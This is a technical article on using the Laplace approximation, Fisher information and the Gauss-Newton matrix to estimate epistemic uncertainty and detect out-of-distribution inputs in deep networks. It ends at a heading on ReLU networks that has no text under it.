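# Laplace approximation and Fisher information for epistemic uncertainty in deep networks

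## The problem and the basic terms

In deep learning, the Laplace approximation is a method for estimating how uncertain a trained neural network's predictions are. Training produces one setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well. The method describes these alternatives with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian's width in each direction depends on how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move that way. Practitioners usually compute this curvature as Fisher information. If the alternative settings give different predictions for a new input, the training data did not determine the answer. Researchers use these differences to put error bars on predictions and to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data.

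A classifier outputs a probability for each class, but it often assigns a high probability to one class even when the input is unfamiliar. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network misclassified only 1.69 percent of the test digits. When they gave it random noise, its highest class probability averaged 91 percent, compared with 86 percent on the real digits it misclassified.

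The cause lies in how a classifier forms its probabilities. For an input $x$ the network computes one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 99.3 percent. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so this probability is the same whether thousands of similar training images determined the gap or none constrained it.

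Overconfidence far from the training data can be proved for ReLU networks, which are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that an input multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gap between the largest logit and the others then widens in proportion to $\alpha$, and the top probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in the region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect.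 Softmax is not the only cause, since the same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose logits fade to zero away from the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes there.

The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have an upper limit, but measurements on images show a milder form of the same overconfidence. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave its top class an average probability of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that belong to none of the ten classes.

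### The network as a probability model

To ask how much the data supports a prediction, one has to treat the weights themselves as uncertain. Write $w$ for the vector of all weights and $f(x,w)$ for the network's outputs. The network then defines a model $p(y\mid x,w)$, the probability of label $y$ for input $x$ if the weights are $w$. For a training set $D$ of $N$ independent pairs $(x_n,y_n)$, the likelihood of a weight setting is the probability it gives to all the observed labels together:

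$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid x_n,w)$$

The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) weights, $w_{\text{MAP}}$, maximize the posterior. The integral $Z$ is over all possible weight settings and has no closed form for a neural network, so the posterior must be approximated.

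Ordinary training already searches for the MAP weights, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, spell out. Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(w\mid D)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\;-\;\log p(w)\;+\;\text{constant}$$

In classification, $-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)$ is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class, and this is exactly the cross-entropy loss. In regression, suppose that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then

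$$-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)=\frac{(y_n-f(x_n,w))^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

which is the squared error, up to scale. The prior term corresponds to weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\delta$ for every weight gives

$$-\log p(w)=\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

and $\delta$, the inverse of the prior variance, is the prior precision.

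Training code usually minimises the average loss per example plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, whereas the negative log posterior contains the sum over examples. Multiplying the training objective by $N$ therefore gives a prior precision of $\delta=N\lambda$. With 50,000 images and $\lambda=0.0005$, the prior precision is 25, so each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.2. Scaling the objective by $N$ does not move its minimum, $w_{\text{MAP}}$, but it changes the width of the posterior and therefore the uncertainty estimates.

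One more object recurs throughout the subject. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights at the input $x$, with one row per output and one column per weight. A small change $\Delta$ in the weights moves the outputs by approximately $J(x)\Delta$:

$$f(x,w_{\text{MAP}}+\Delta)\approx f(x,w_{\text{MAP}})+J(x)\,\Delta$$

A network with ten classes and a million weights has a Jacobian with ten rows and a million columns. The Jacobian differs for each input, so the same weight change can strongly alter one prediction and leave another unchanged.

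### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains however much one collects. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both with a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. For a pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, the uncertainty should be aleatoric, because people who wrote such strokes sometimes meant one digit and sometimes the other, and more examples would not remove the ambiguity. For a picture of a shirt, it should be epistemic, because the training digits contain no information about how to handle clothing.

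A softmax output can express the ambiguity of the pen stroke, because training on overlapping classes pushes the probabilities towards the proportions in which the labels occur, say 60 to 40. Training does not constrain the output for the shirt in this way. Softmax is therefore often said to capture aleatoric uncertainty but miss epistemic uncertainty. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reprints a list of such statements in an appendix. In the Bayesian description, epistemic uncertainty is represented by the spread of the posterior over weights, which a single trained network does not retain.

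Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as either kind depending on the class of models and the features available. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible for a given kind of input and model. For instance, the ambiguous stroke might stop being ambiguous if the network also received a recording of the pen's movement.

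### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

Epistemic uncertainty is usually tested in practice by out-of-distribution detection. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Using an epistemic score assumes that OOD inputs are the ones on which the plausible weight settings disagree, an assumption that a later section returns to. The simplest baseline, which every more elaborate method has to beat, needs no posterior. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability and treated low values as a sign that an input is OOD.

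Benchmarks commonly divide OOD data into near-OOD, which closely resembles the training data, and far-OOD, which hardly resembles it. For a network trained on MNIST digits, handwritten letters are near-OOD and greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles are far-OOD.

Researchers mostly report two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose four ID images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. There are twelve pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The OOD image at 0.4 outscores three ID images, the one at 0.5 also outscores three, and the one at 0.7 outscores all four, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

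FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 percent, measures detection performance at a single threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold so that 95 percent of ID images are classified as ID, and report the fraction of OOD images that are also classified as ID. Lower is better. Some papers swap the roles of the two classes, so figures from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers assign those roles the same way.

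The same detector can look good by AUROC and poor by FPR95. On the CIFAR-10 network described above, with house numbers as the OOD data, top softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.850. Its FPR95 was 0.783, meaning that a threshold that kept 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images also let through 78 percent of the house numbers. Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the threshold wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary inputs, even a detector that catches every OOD input raises about fifty false alarms for each OOD input it catches.

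Hein and colleagues also measured how well the softmax baseline detects near and far data. For their MNIST network, the AUROC was 0.883 on handwritten letters and 0.996 on grey CIFAR-10 photographs. But their CIFAR-10 network separated its own test images slightly less well from smoothed noise (0.827) than from CIFAR-100 (0.856), a set of similar photographs in other classes. Data that looks far from the training data to a person need not be far from it in the features that the network computes.

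Results like 0.996 suggest that softmax confidence contains some epistemic information, as Pearce and colleagues argue. In the literature, they found AUROCs of 75 to 99 percent for softmax confidence across datasets and architectures, with methods designed to estimate uncertainty typically adding only 1 to 5 points. Part of their explanation is that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. An image without those features tends to produce weaker activations in the last layer, hence smaller logits and a flatter softmax. This also helps explain the MNIST experiment with noise, where the AUROC was 90 percent even though confidence on the noise averaged 91 percent, because real digits received even higher probabilities. Softmax confidence is therefore often useful for ranking inputs, even though its value does not measure how much data supports a prediction.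 The ranking fails when OOD inputs overlap with the training classes in the last layer, and Pearce and colleagues found that this overlap causes more of the failures than the growth in confidence far from the training data that Hein and colleagues proved.

### From Laplace to deep networks

The Laplace approximation is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in a 1774 memoir approximated an integral using only the region around the integrand's peak. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes the memoir as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, the reasoning from observations back to their causes. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Denker and LeCun (1990) applied the method to neural networks in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. They fitted a Gaussian around a trained network's weights and derived an error bar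 for each output. To reduce computation, they used only the second derivative of the loss with respect to each weight separately. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, developed the approach into a full framework, with error bars on weights and outputs and a Bayesian criterion for comparing models that penalises needless complexity. Daxberger and colleagues credit MacKay with first proposing the approximation for neural networks, though Denker and LeCun had already published a simpler version. As networks grew, the full curvature matrix became too large to use, because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a million weights. Research on faster training algorithms eventually produced compact approximations to that matrix and software to compute them. Daxberger and colleagues packaged these in a library that can add a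 Laplace approximation to a trained network, even a downloaded one.

Denker and LeCun's calculation had two steps, which later versions keep. The first is to find the range of weights consistent with the training data, and the second is to find how sensitive the output is to movement within that range. A prediction is uncertain if it would change under weight changes that the training data permits. For example, suppose a classifier has two input pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a single logit $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the second pixel was black (zero) in every training image. The data then fixes $w_1$, say at 4, but contains no information about $w_2$. Weight decay sets $w_2$ to zero, so for an image with both pixels lit, the trained classifier has a logit of 4 and a confidence of 98 percent. But under a prior with a standard deviation of 3, values of $w_2$ from −3 to 3 are plausible, and over that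 range the confidence runs from 73 to 99.9 percent. The posterior has about 9 percent of its probability on values of $w_2$ that would reverse the decision. For an image with only the first pixel lit, changing $w_2$ has no effect, so the training data supports the 98 percent confidence.

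## A Gaussian posterior from a trained network

The range of plausible weights was obvious in the two-pixel example, but for a real network it has to be computed. The Laplace approximation estimates it from the shape of the posterior at its peak.

### From the loss to a Gaussian

Write $\mathcal{L}(w)$ for the part of the negative log posterior that depends on the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w),\qquad p(w\mid D)=\frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}(w)}}{Z}$$

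The MAP weights minimise $\mathcal{L}$. With $\Delta=w-w_{\text{MAP}}$ for the distance from them, the second-order Taylor expansion is

$$\mathcal{L}(w)\approx\mathcal{L}(w_{\text{MAP}})+g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top A\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the vector of first derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ at the MAP weights and $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives there. At a minimum all first derivatives are zero, so the middle term disappears. Putting the rest back into the exponential gives

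$$p(w\mid D)\approx\text{constant}\times\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top A\,\Delta\right)$$

This is the density of a Gaussian with mean $w_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that third and higher derivatives contribute little where the posterior has most of its probability.

The matrix $A$ has one part from the data and one from the prior. For a Gaussian prior with precision $\delta$,

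$$A=H+\delta I,\qquad H=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_w^2\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\Big|_{w_{\text{MAP}}}$$

The prior term has a plus sign because the penalty $\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ curves upwards. The preprint by Daxberger and colleagues has a minus sign there, which is a misprint because it would give a negative variance in any direction where the loss on the data has no curvature.

The variance along an eigenvector of $H$ is $1/(h+\delta)$, where the eigenvalue $h$ is the data curvature in that direction. The second pixel in the earlier example was black in every training image, so $h=0$ for its weight, and with a prior standard deviation of 3 the variance stays at $1/\delta=9$. $H$ is a sum over training examples, so it grows with the data, while $\delta$ stays fixed. Doubling the data with similar images roughly halves the variance where $h$ is large and leaves it unchanged where $h$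 is zero, which is how epistemic uncertainty should behave. The Fisher information matrix, which usually replaces $H$ in practice, has no negative eigenvalues.

### A coin with one weight

The simplest possible case is a network with a single weight $w$ that is itself the logit of heads, so that the probability of heads is $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. Suppose that ten tosses give nine heads, and take a flat prior on $w$. Then

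$$\mathcal{L}(w)=10\log(1+e^{w})-9w,\qquad \mathcal{L}'(w)=10p-9,\qquad \mathcal{L}''(w)=10\,p(1-p)$$

The first derivative is zero at $p=0.9$, which gives $w=\ln 9=2.197$. The curvature there is $10\times0.9\times0.1=0.9$, so the Gaussian has a variance of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 1.05. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.13 to 4.26 for the logit, or from about 0.53 to 0.99 for the probability of heads.

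Under a flat prior on the logit, the exact posterior density for the probability of heads is $9p^8$, and its central 95 percent interval is 0.66 to 0.997. The Gaussian interval is too low because the exact posterior has a long tail toward large positive logits. Increasing an already large logit barely changes the probability of heads, so the data provide only weak evidence against large values. The exact variance of $w$ is 1.76, compared with 1.11 for the Gaussian. The Gaussian also gives a 1.9 percent chance that the coin favours tails, nearly ten times the exact figure of 0.2 percent. With 90 heads in 100 tosses, the approximation is good, with a Gaussian variance of 0.111 and an exact variance of 0.116.

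The method fails if all ten tosses are heads. The loss is then $10\log(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ increases, so there is no peak to expand around. Adding a prior restores the peak. With a prior standard deviation of 3, it lies at $w=3.28$, a probability of 0.96, and the interval is 0.60 to 0.998. With a standard deviation of 1, the peak moves to a probability of 0.84. A classifier that gets every training example right has the same problem, since scaling up its last layer always raises the likelihood. Weight decay, which acts as the prior, stops the weights from growing indefinitely, so the choice of prior matters a good deal.

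### Setting the prior precision

The Gaussian also supplies an estimate of the integral $Z$, known as the evidence or marginal likelihood. It is the probability that the model, with its prior, gave to the observed labels before seeing them. For $d$ weights, integrating the Gaussian gives

$$Z\approx e^{-\mathcal{L}(w_{\text{MAP}})}\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,(\det A)^{-1/2}$$

When one writes out the normalised Gaussian prior, the factors of $2\pi$ cancel:

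$$\log Z\approx\log p(D\mid w_{\text{MAP}})-\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2-\frac12\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{H}{\delta}\right)$$

The first term rewards fit and the second penalises large weights. The third equals $-\frac12\sum_i\log(1+h_i/\delta)$, where the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. It penalises a prior much wider than the range of weights that fit the data, because such a prior spreads its probability over many weight settings that fit badly. A flat direction has $h_i=0$ and adds nothing to the sum.

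The coin with nine heads in ten shows how the terms trade off for three prior standard deviations (entries rounded):

| Prior standard deviation | Probability of heads at the peak | Fit | Weight penalty | Width penalty | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | −3.78 | −0.77 | −0.50 | −5.05 |
| 2 | 0.86 | −3.34 | −0.40 | −0.89 | −4.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −3.25 | −0.02 | −2.26 | −5.54 |

A standard deviation of 1 pulls the weight too far towards zero, and one of 10 is needlessly vague. The intermediate value has the highest evidence. If the trained weights and $H$ stay fixed, setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives the condition

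$$\delta=\frac{\gamma}{\lVert w_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2},\qquad \gamma=\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\delta}$$

Each term of $\gamma$ is close to 1 if the data fixes that direction and close to 0 if the prior does, so $\gamma$ is roughly the number of well-determined directions. In practice one starts with a guess for $\delta$, computes the right-hand side and repeats with the result. For the coin, a guess of 0.25 gives 0.26, so a standard deviation of 2 is close to the best value.

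$\delta$ is more commonly chosen by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that gives held-out labels the highest probability. Daxberger and colleagues note that some researchers also use OOD data for this tuning, which affects how to interpret those researchers' detection results. Maximising the evidence needs no held-out data and remains practical when there are many precisions to set. Cross-validation with ten values for each of 50 layers would mean trying $10^{50}$ combinations. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that the approximate evidence is a concave function of the precisions when the weights are fixed, so gradient ascent finds the maximum.

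Changing $\delta$ changes the loss, so the old weights no longer minimise it. MacKay therefore retrained the network after each update. Retraining a large network repeatedly takes too much compute, so current practice computes $\delta$ once and keeps the original weights. The expansion is then no longer centred on a minimum of the loss, and in modern networks the original weights usually weren't at a minimum even before $\delta$ changed.

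### When training stops short of a peak

Practitioners train with noisy gradients from small batches and often stop when held-out accuracy stops improving, even if the loss has not reached its minimum. In that case the gradient $g$ at the stopping point $\tilde w$ is not zero. The quadratic expansion has its lowest point at $\tilde w-A^{-1}g$, but the usual method still centres the Gaussian on $\tilde w$. If training on the coin had stopped at $w=1$, the Gaussian would have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the true peak at 2.197 would lie 1.7 standard deviations from its centre.

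Normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activations to a standard size, make the problem worse, and nearly all modern networks contain them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive number $k$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but a smaller $k$ always reduces the weight-decay penalty. Antorán and colleagues conclude that the loss of a normalised network has no local minimum for longer training to reach. The value of $k$ when training ends depends on the learning rate and batch size, which are unrelated to how much the data supports a prediction.

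The error bars nevertheless depend on $k$. Take a single normalised weight and suppose that at $k=1$ the output has derivative $j$ with respect to it and the data curvature is $h$. Scaling the weight by $k$ divides the derivative by $k$ and the curvature by $k^2$. The weight's contribution to the output variance, which is the squared derivative times the weight's variance, becomes

$$\frac{(j/k)^2}{h/k^2+\delta}=\frac{j^2}{h+k^2\delta}$$

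With $\delta$ fixed, a network that ends training with larger weights gets narrower error bars, even though it makes the same predictions. This dependence cancels if $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$. The normalised weights then need their own prior precision, since one value shared with the rest of the network cannot scale correctly for every group. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate precision for each normalised group, in practice usually one per layer.

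They deal with the missing minimum by replacing the network with its first-order expansion in the weights around $\tilde w$, so that the Gaussian describes this linear model instead. The linear model's loss is convex, so with weight decay it has exactly one minimum, $w_*$, which gradient descent can find without retraining the network. They alternate between finding $w_*$ for the current precisions and updating the precisions to maximise the evidence, with $\lVert w_*\rVert^2$ in place of $\lVert\tilde w\rVert^2$ in the formula. The predictions still come from the trained network, and only the width of the error bars changes.

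On a small regression problem, the uncorrected method produced error bars wider than the spread of the targets, and the correction removed the excess. The largest test used ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 23 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs. With one shared precision, the correction lowered the average negative log-likelihood on test images from 0.570 to 0.190, which means the geometric mean probability given to the correct class rose from 57 to 83 percent. Both versions used the same trained network, so the whole difference came from the error bars. A simplified linear model without a constant term lowered the negative log-likelihood further, to 0.112. The simplification also helped in a variant without normalisation layers, where its derivation does not hold, so the theory cannot explain all of the gain.

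Separate precisions helped a good deal in an image-reconstruction network and only modestly in normalised classifiers, and they made the results worse in one small network without normalisation layers. More thorough training did not help. Antorán and colleagues found that the predictions from the uncorrected and corrected evidence grew further apart as training continued. Non-convergence therefore looks repairable for the linearised version of the method. A Laplace approximation that keeps the original, nonlinear network has no convex loss to use instead, and Antorán and colleagues warn that its evidence estimates can be badly biased.

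### More than one peak

A neural network's posterior has many peaks, but a Gaussian can represent only one. Most of the peaks are copies of one another, because swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 100 hidden units therefore has $100!$ equivalent arrangements, or about $10^{158}$, each with a peak of the same height and shape. A Gaussian around one of these peaks gives the same predictions as an equal mixture of Gaussians around all of them. Using only one peak underestimates the evidence, but by the same factor for every prior precision, so the precision that maximizes the evidence does not change.

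Multiple peaks are a problem when the network computes different functions at them. Suppose two training runs from different random starting weights fit the data equally well. For an unfamiliar image, one network gives a logit of 3 and the other a logit of −3, each with a Laplace standard deviation of 1. Either Gaussian alone supports a confident answer, but the two answers contradict each other.

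The standard reply is to fit a Gaussian around each of several trained networks and combine them into a mixture of Laplace approximations:

$$p(w\mid D)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(w;\,w_k,\,A_k^{-1}\right)$$

Here $w_k$ and $A_k$ are the weights and curvature of network $k$, and the mixing proportions $\pi_k$ add up to 1. In the example, with equal proportions, the mixture gives the logit a mean of 0 and a variance of $1^2+3^2=10$. The 1 is the variance within each Gaussian, and the 9 is the variance between their means. In principle each $\pi_k$ should be proportional to the evidence around its peak. But with millions of weights, a small relative error in the log evidence can push one $\pi_k$ close to 1, so equal proportions are the safer choice.

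A mixture of $K$ Gaussians requires $K$ training runs and $K$ curvature matrices, so it loses the main practical attraction of the Laplace approximation, which is that it works on a single, already-trained network. A mixture of five Gaussians also covers only five peaks.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis that includes a version of Antorán and colleagues' work, treats a neural network's error bars as those of a linear model built around one trained network. It does not attempt to compute exact posterior regions or exact evidence. The error bars measure how tightly the data constrains predictions near that trained solution, but not how much other solutions disagree with it. On this reading, an input can have narrow error bars and still get a different prediction from another training run.

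### Flat directions and the large-data theorem

The coin's Gaussian approximation improved with more tosses, and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees such an improvement for a broad class of models. As data accumulates, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting parameters, with the inverse curvature as its covariance. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that different parameter values give different predictions and that the curvature is positive in every direction. Neural networks generally violate both conditions, and statisticians call such models singular.

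A network with 10 million weights and ten outputs per image, trained on 50,000 images, produces 500,000 output values on the training set. To first order, at most 500,000 independent directions in weight space can change those values. At least 9.5 million directions, or 95 percent, are therefore flat, meaning that they leave every training output unchanged to first order.

The theorem fails, for example, for a model with two weights whose output is $w_1w_2x$. Suppose we have 10,000 observations at $x=1$ with noise variance 1, the labels average zero, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. Up to a constant, the data term of the loss is $5{,}000\,(w_1w_2)^2$. This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best fits form a cross in the plane. More data concentrates the posterior around this cross but never makes it an ellipse. The MAP weights are at the centre of the cross,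 where all second derivatives of $(w_1w_2)^2$ are zero, so the Laplace approximation returns the prior unchanged, however many observations there are.

In this example, the exact posterior standard deviation of the output at $x=1$ is about 0.009. Drawing weights from the Laplace Gaussian gives 1, which is more than a hundred times too large. Using the linear expansion gives 0, because the Jacobian is also zero at the centre. The evidence is also wrong by a factor of about 23, because the curvature in the formula is zero and so adds no penalty.

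Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies these models, corrects the evidence by replacing the number of parameters with the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The log evidence loses $\lambda\log N$ as the number of examples $N$ grows. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda=d/2$. In a singular model $\lambda$ is smaller, for instance $1/2$ instead of 1 for the two-weight example. Researchers estimate a local version of the coefficient by sampling weights near a trained solution. But the coefficient is one number for the whole solution and contains no covariance, so it cannot be used to identify which inputs have uncertain predictions.

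The Gaussian can be defended without the large-data theorem. Adding $\delta I$ makes the curvature positive in every direction, so the covariance exists for any amount of data. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) split this covariance into two parts in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. The variance is $1/(h_i+\delta)$ in directions that the data constrains and $1/\delta$ in flat ones, so all the spread in flat directions comes from the prior. If a model is linear in its weights and has Gaussian noise, this Gaussian is the exact posterior, however many flat directions there are.

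The quality of the approximation then depends on how far from the trained weights the network stays close to linear. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and 9.5 million flat directions, a typical draw from the Gaussian lies about $0.2\times\sqrt{9{,}500{,}000}\approx 600$ from the trained weights, although each weight has moved by only about 0.2. The curvature at the trained weights is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

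### Different weights, same function

Some directions are flat because the data does not test them, like the weight of the pixel that was always black. Others are flat because different weights compute exactly the same function on every input. Roy and colleagues illustrate the latter with

$$f(x)=w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$$

Dividing $w_1$ by a positive number $\alpha$ and multiplying $w_2$ by $\alpha$ does not change the network's function, so the pairs $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$, $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ are equivalent. Such pairs lie on a curve in weight space along which the likelihood is constant. A Gaussian has elliptical contours, so it cannot follow this curve.

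Roy and colleagues object that approximate posteriors assign different densities to identical functions. Taken literally, this objection also applies to the exact posterior under weight decay, since the prior favours (1, 1) over (0.1, 10). The more damaging fault is that the Gaussian extends in a straight line, while the weights that fit the data well lie along a curve. Suppose that 100 observations at $x=1$, with noise variance 1, have labels averaging 1, and that the prior standard deviation is 1. Training ends very close to (1, 1), where the flat direction increases one weight and decreases the other by the same amount. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the usual replacement for the Hessian, the data curvature in this direction is zero, so the Gaussian keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. Moving one standard deviation in this direction gives (1.71, 0.29), where the output at $x=1$ is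 0.5 instead of 1. The observed labels are about 270,000 times less likely under these weights than at the peak, but the weights are an ordinary draw from the Gaussian.

The covariance also depends on which point of the curve training reaches. The data curvature for $w_1$ is $100\,w_2^2$, which is 100 at (1, 1) and 10,000 at (0.1, 10). Weight decay favours the balanced pair if training converges. If training stops early, the network may end up elsewhere and get a different covariance for the same function.

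Linearising the network removes the misfit in this example. The linear expansion of the output at $x=1$ around (1, 1) is $1+(w_1-1)+(w_2-1)$. The two changes cancel along the flat direction, so the output stays at 1. Roy and colleagues prove the general result that, in the linearised model, the part of a weight change that lies in the flat directions has no effect on any training prediction. They offer this as the reason why sampled weights often give predictions that fit badly in the original network but fit well in the linear expansion. To check this, they added training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, which leaves fewer flat directions. The misfit of the sampled networks shrank. But more data also narrows the Gaussian in the directions it constrains, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

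They also propose a posterior sampled by a method called Laplace diffusion. A draw from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian is one long random step shaped by the curvature at the trained weights. Laplace diffusion takes many short steps, recomputes the curvature after each one, and moves only in directions that change the training predictions. On MNIST digits, a network with 44,000 weights reached 98.7 percent accuracy with Laplace diffusion and 92.6 percent with linearised Laplace. On CIFAR-10, a network with 270,000 weights reached 90.5 and 86.3 percent, respectively. All methods used the same prior precision, and tuning it separately for each might have changed the gap.

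Restricting the steps in this way has a drawback, which the two-pixel example shows. Changing the weight of the second pixel alters no training prediction, so Laplace diffusion would leave that weight at zero and assign no uncertainty to an image in which that pixel is lit. The restriction removes directions that could change predictions on new inputs along with those that never change any prediction. Roy and colleagues describe a companion method that moves only along the flat directions. It has zero variance on the training inputs and positive variance on any new input whose prediction those movements can change, which would include the image with both pixels lit. Their benchmarks used Laplace diffusion, which still detected OOD images better than linearised Laplace did, so on real networks the directions it keeps evidently contain useful information about unfamiliar inputs.

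Neither version is easy to use on a large network. The repeated steps multiply the running time, and the invariance holds only with the full curvature matrix, not with the compact approximations that make Laplace methods practical at that scale.

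## Hessian, Gauss-Newton matrix and Fisher information

The covariance of the Laplace Gaussian depends on $H$, the Hessian of the loss on the training data. Instead of $H$, software usually computes the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) or the Fisher information matrix, and sometimes the empirical Fisher, which takes less compute. The GGN and the Fisher are the same matrix for most networks, but the Hessian and the empirical Fisher can both differ from it substantially.

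Besides its size, $H$ has the problem that it can have negative eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is −10 and the prior precision is 25, the Gaussian has a precision of 15 in that direction. Lowering the prior precision to 5 makes it −5, which is impossible for a Gaussian. The precision cannot be negative at a minimum of the full loss, but training often stops short of one, and practitioners often change the prior precision after training.

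### Splitting the Hessian

The weights affect the loss only through the network's outputs. Applying the chain rule twice therefore splits the Hessian into two sums:

$$H=\underbrace{\sum_{n} J(x_n)^\top\Lambda_n\,J(x_n)}_{G}\;+\;\sum_{n}\sum_{k} r_{nk}\,\nabla_w^2 f_k(x_n,w)$$

Here $r_{nk}$ is the first derivative of example $n$'s loss with respect to output $k$, and $\Lambda_n$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the outputs. The first sum, $G$, is the GGN. In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $r_n$ is the prediction error, or residual, divided by $\sigma^2$, and $\Lambda_n$ is the identity divided by $\sigma^2$. In classification, $r_n$ is also a kind of residual, the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class.

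*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial with code, derives the GGN in a second way. It replaces the network with its first-order expansion in the weights, keeps the loss as it is, and takes the Hessian. The expansion is linear in the weights, so its second derivatives are zero and the second sum disappears. The GGN is therefore the exact Hessian of the loss for the linear model that Antorán and colleagues use in place of the network.

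The GGN has no negative eigenvalues, because both losses are convex in the outputs. All negative eigenvalues of $H$ come from the second sum, which is small under any of these conditions:

- The residuals are close to zero. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between $H$ and $G$ in terms of the residuals. If no output has curvature above $\beta$ in any weight direction, the largest eigenvalue of $H-G$ in absolute value is at most $\beta\sum_{n,k}|r_{nk}|$. (The paper prints the left side squared, but the bound holds in general only without the square.)
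- The residuals cancel. If the model's probabilities are right, the residuals at each input average zero over the label noise, so the second sum grows more slowly with the data than the first.
- The network is linear in the weights under study. This is true of the final linear layer with all others held constant, and Daxberger and colleagues note that the Hessian and the GGN coincide there.

### The claim about ReLU networks

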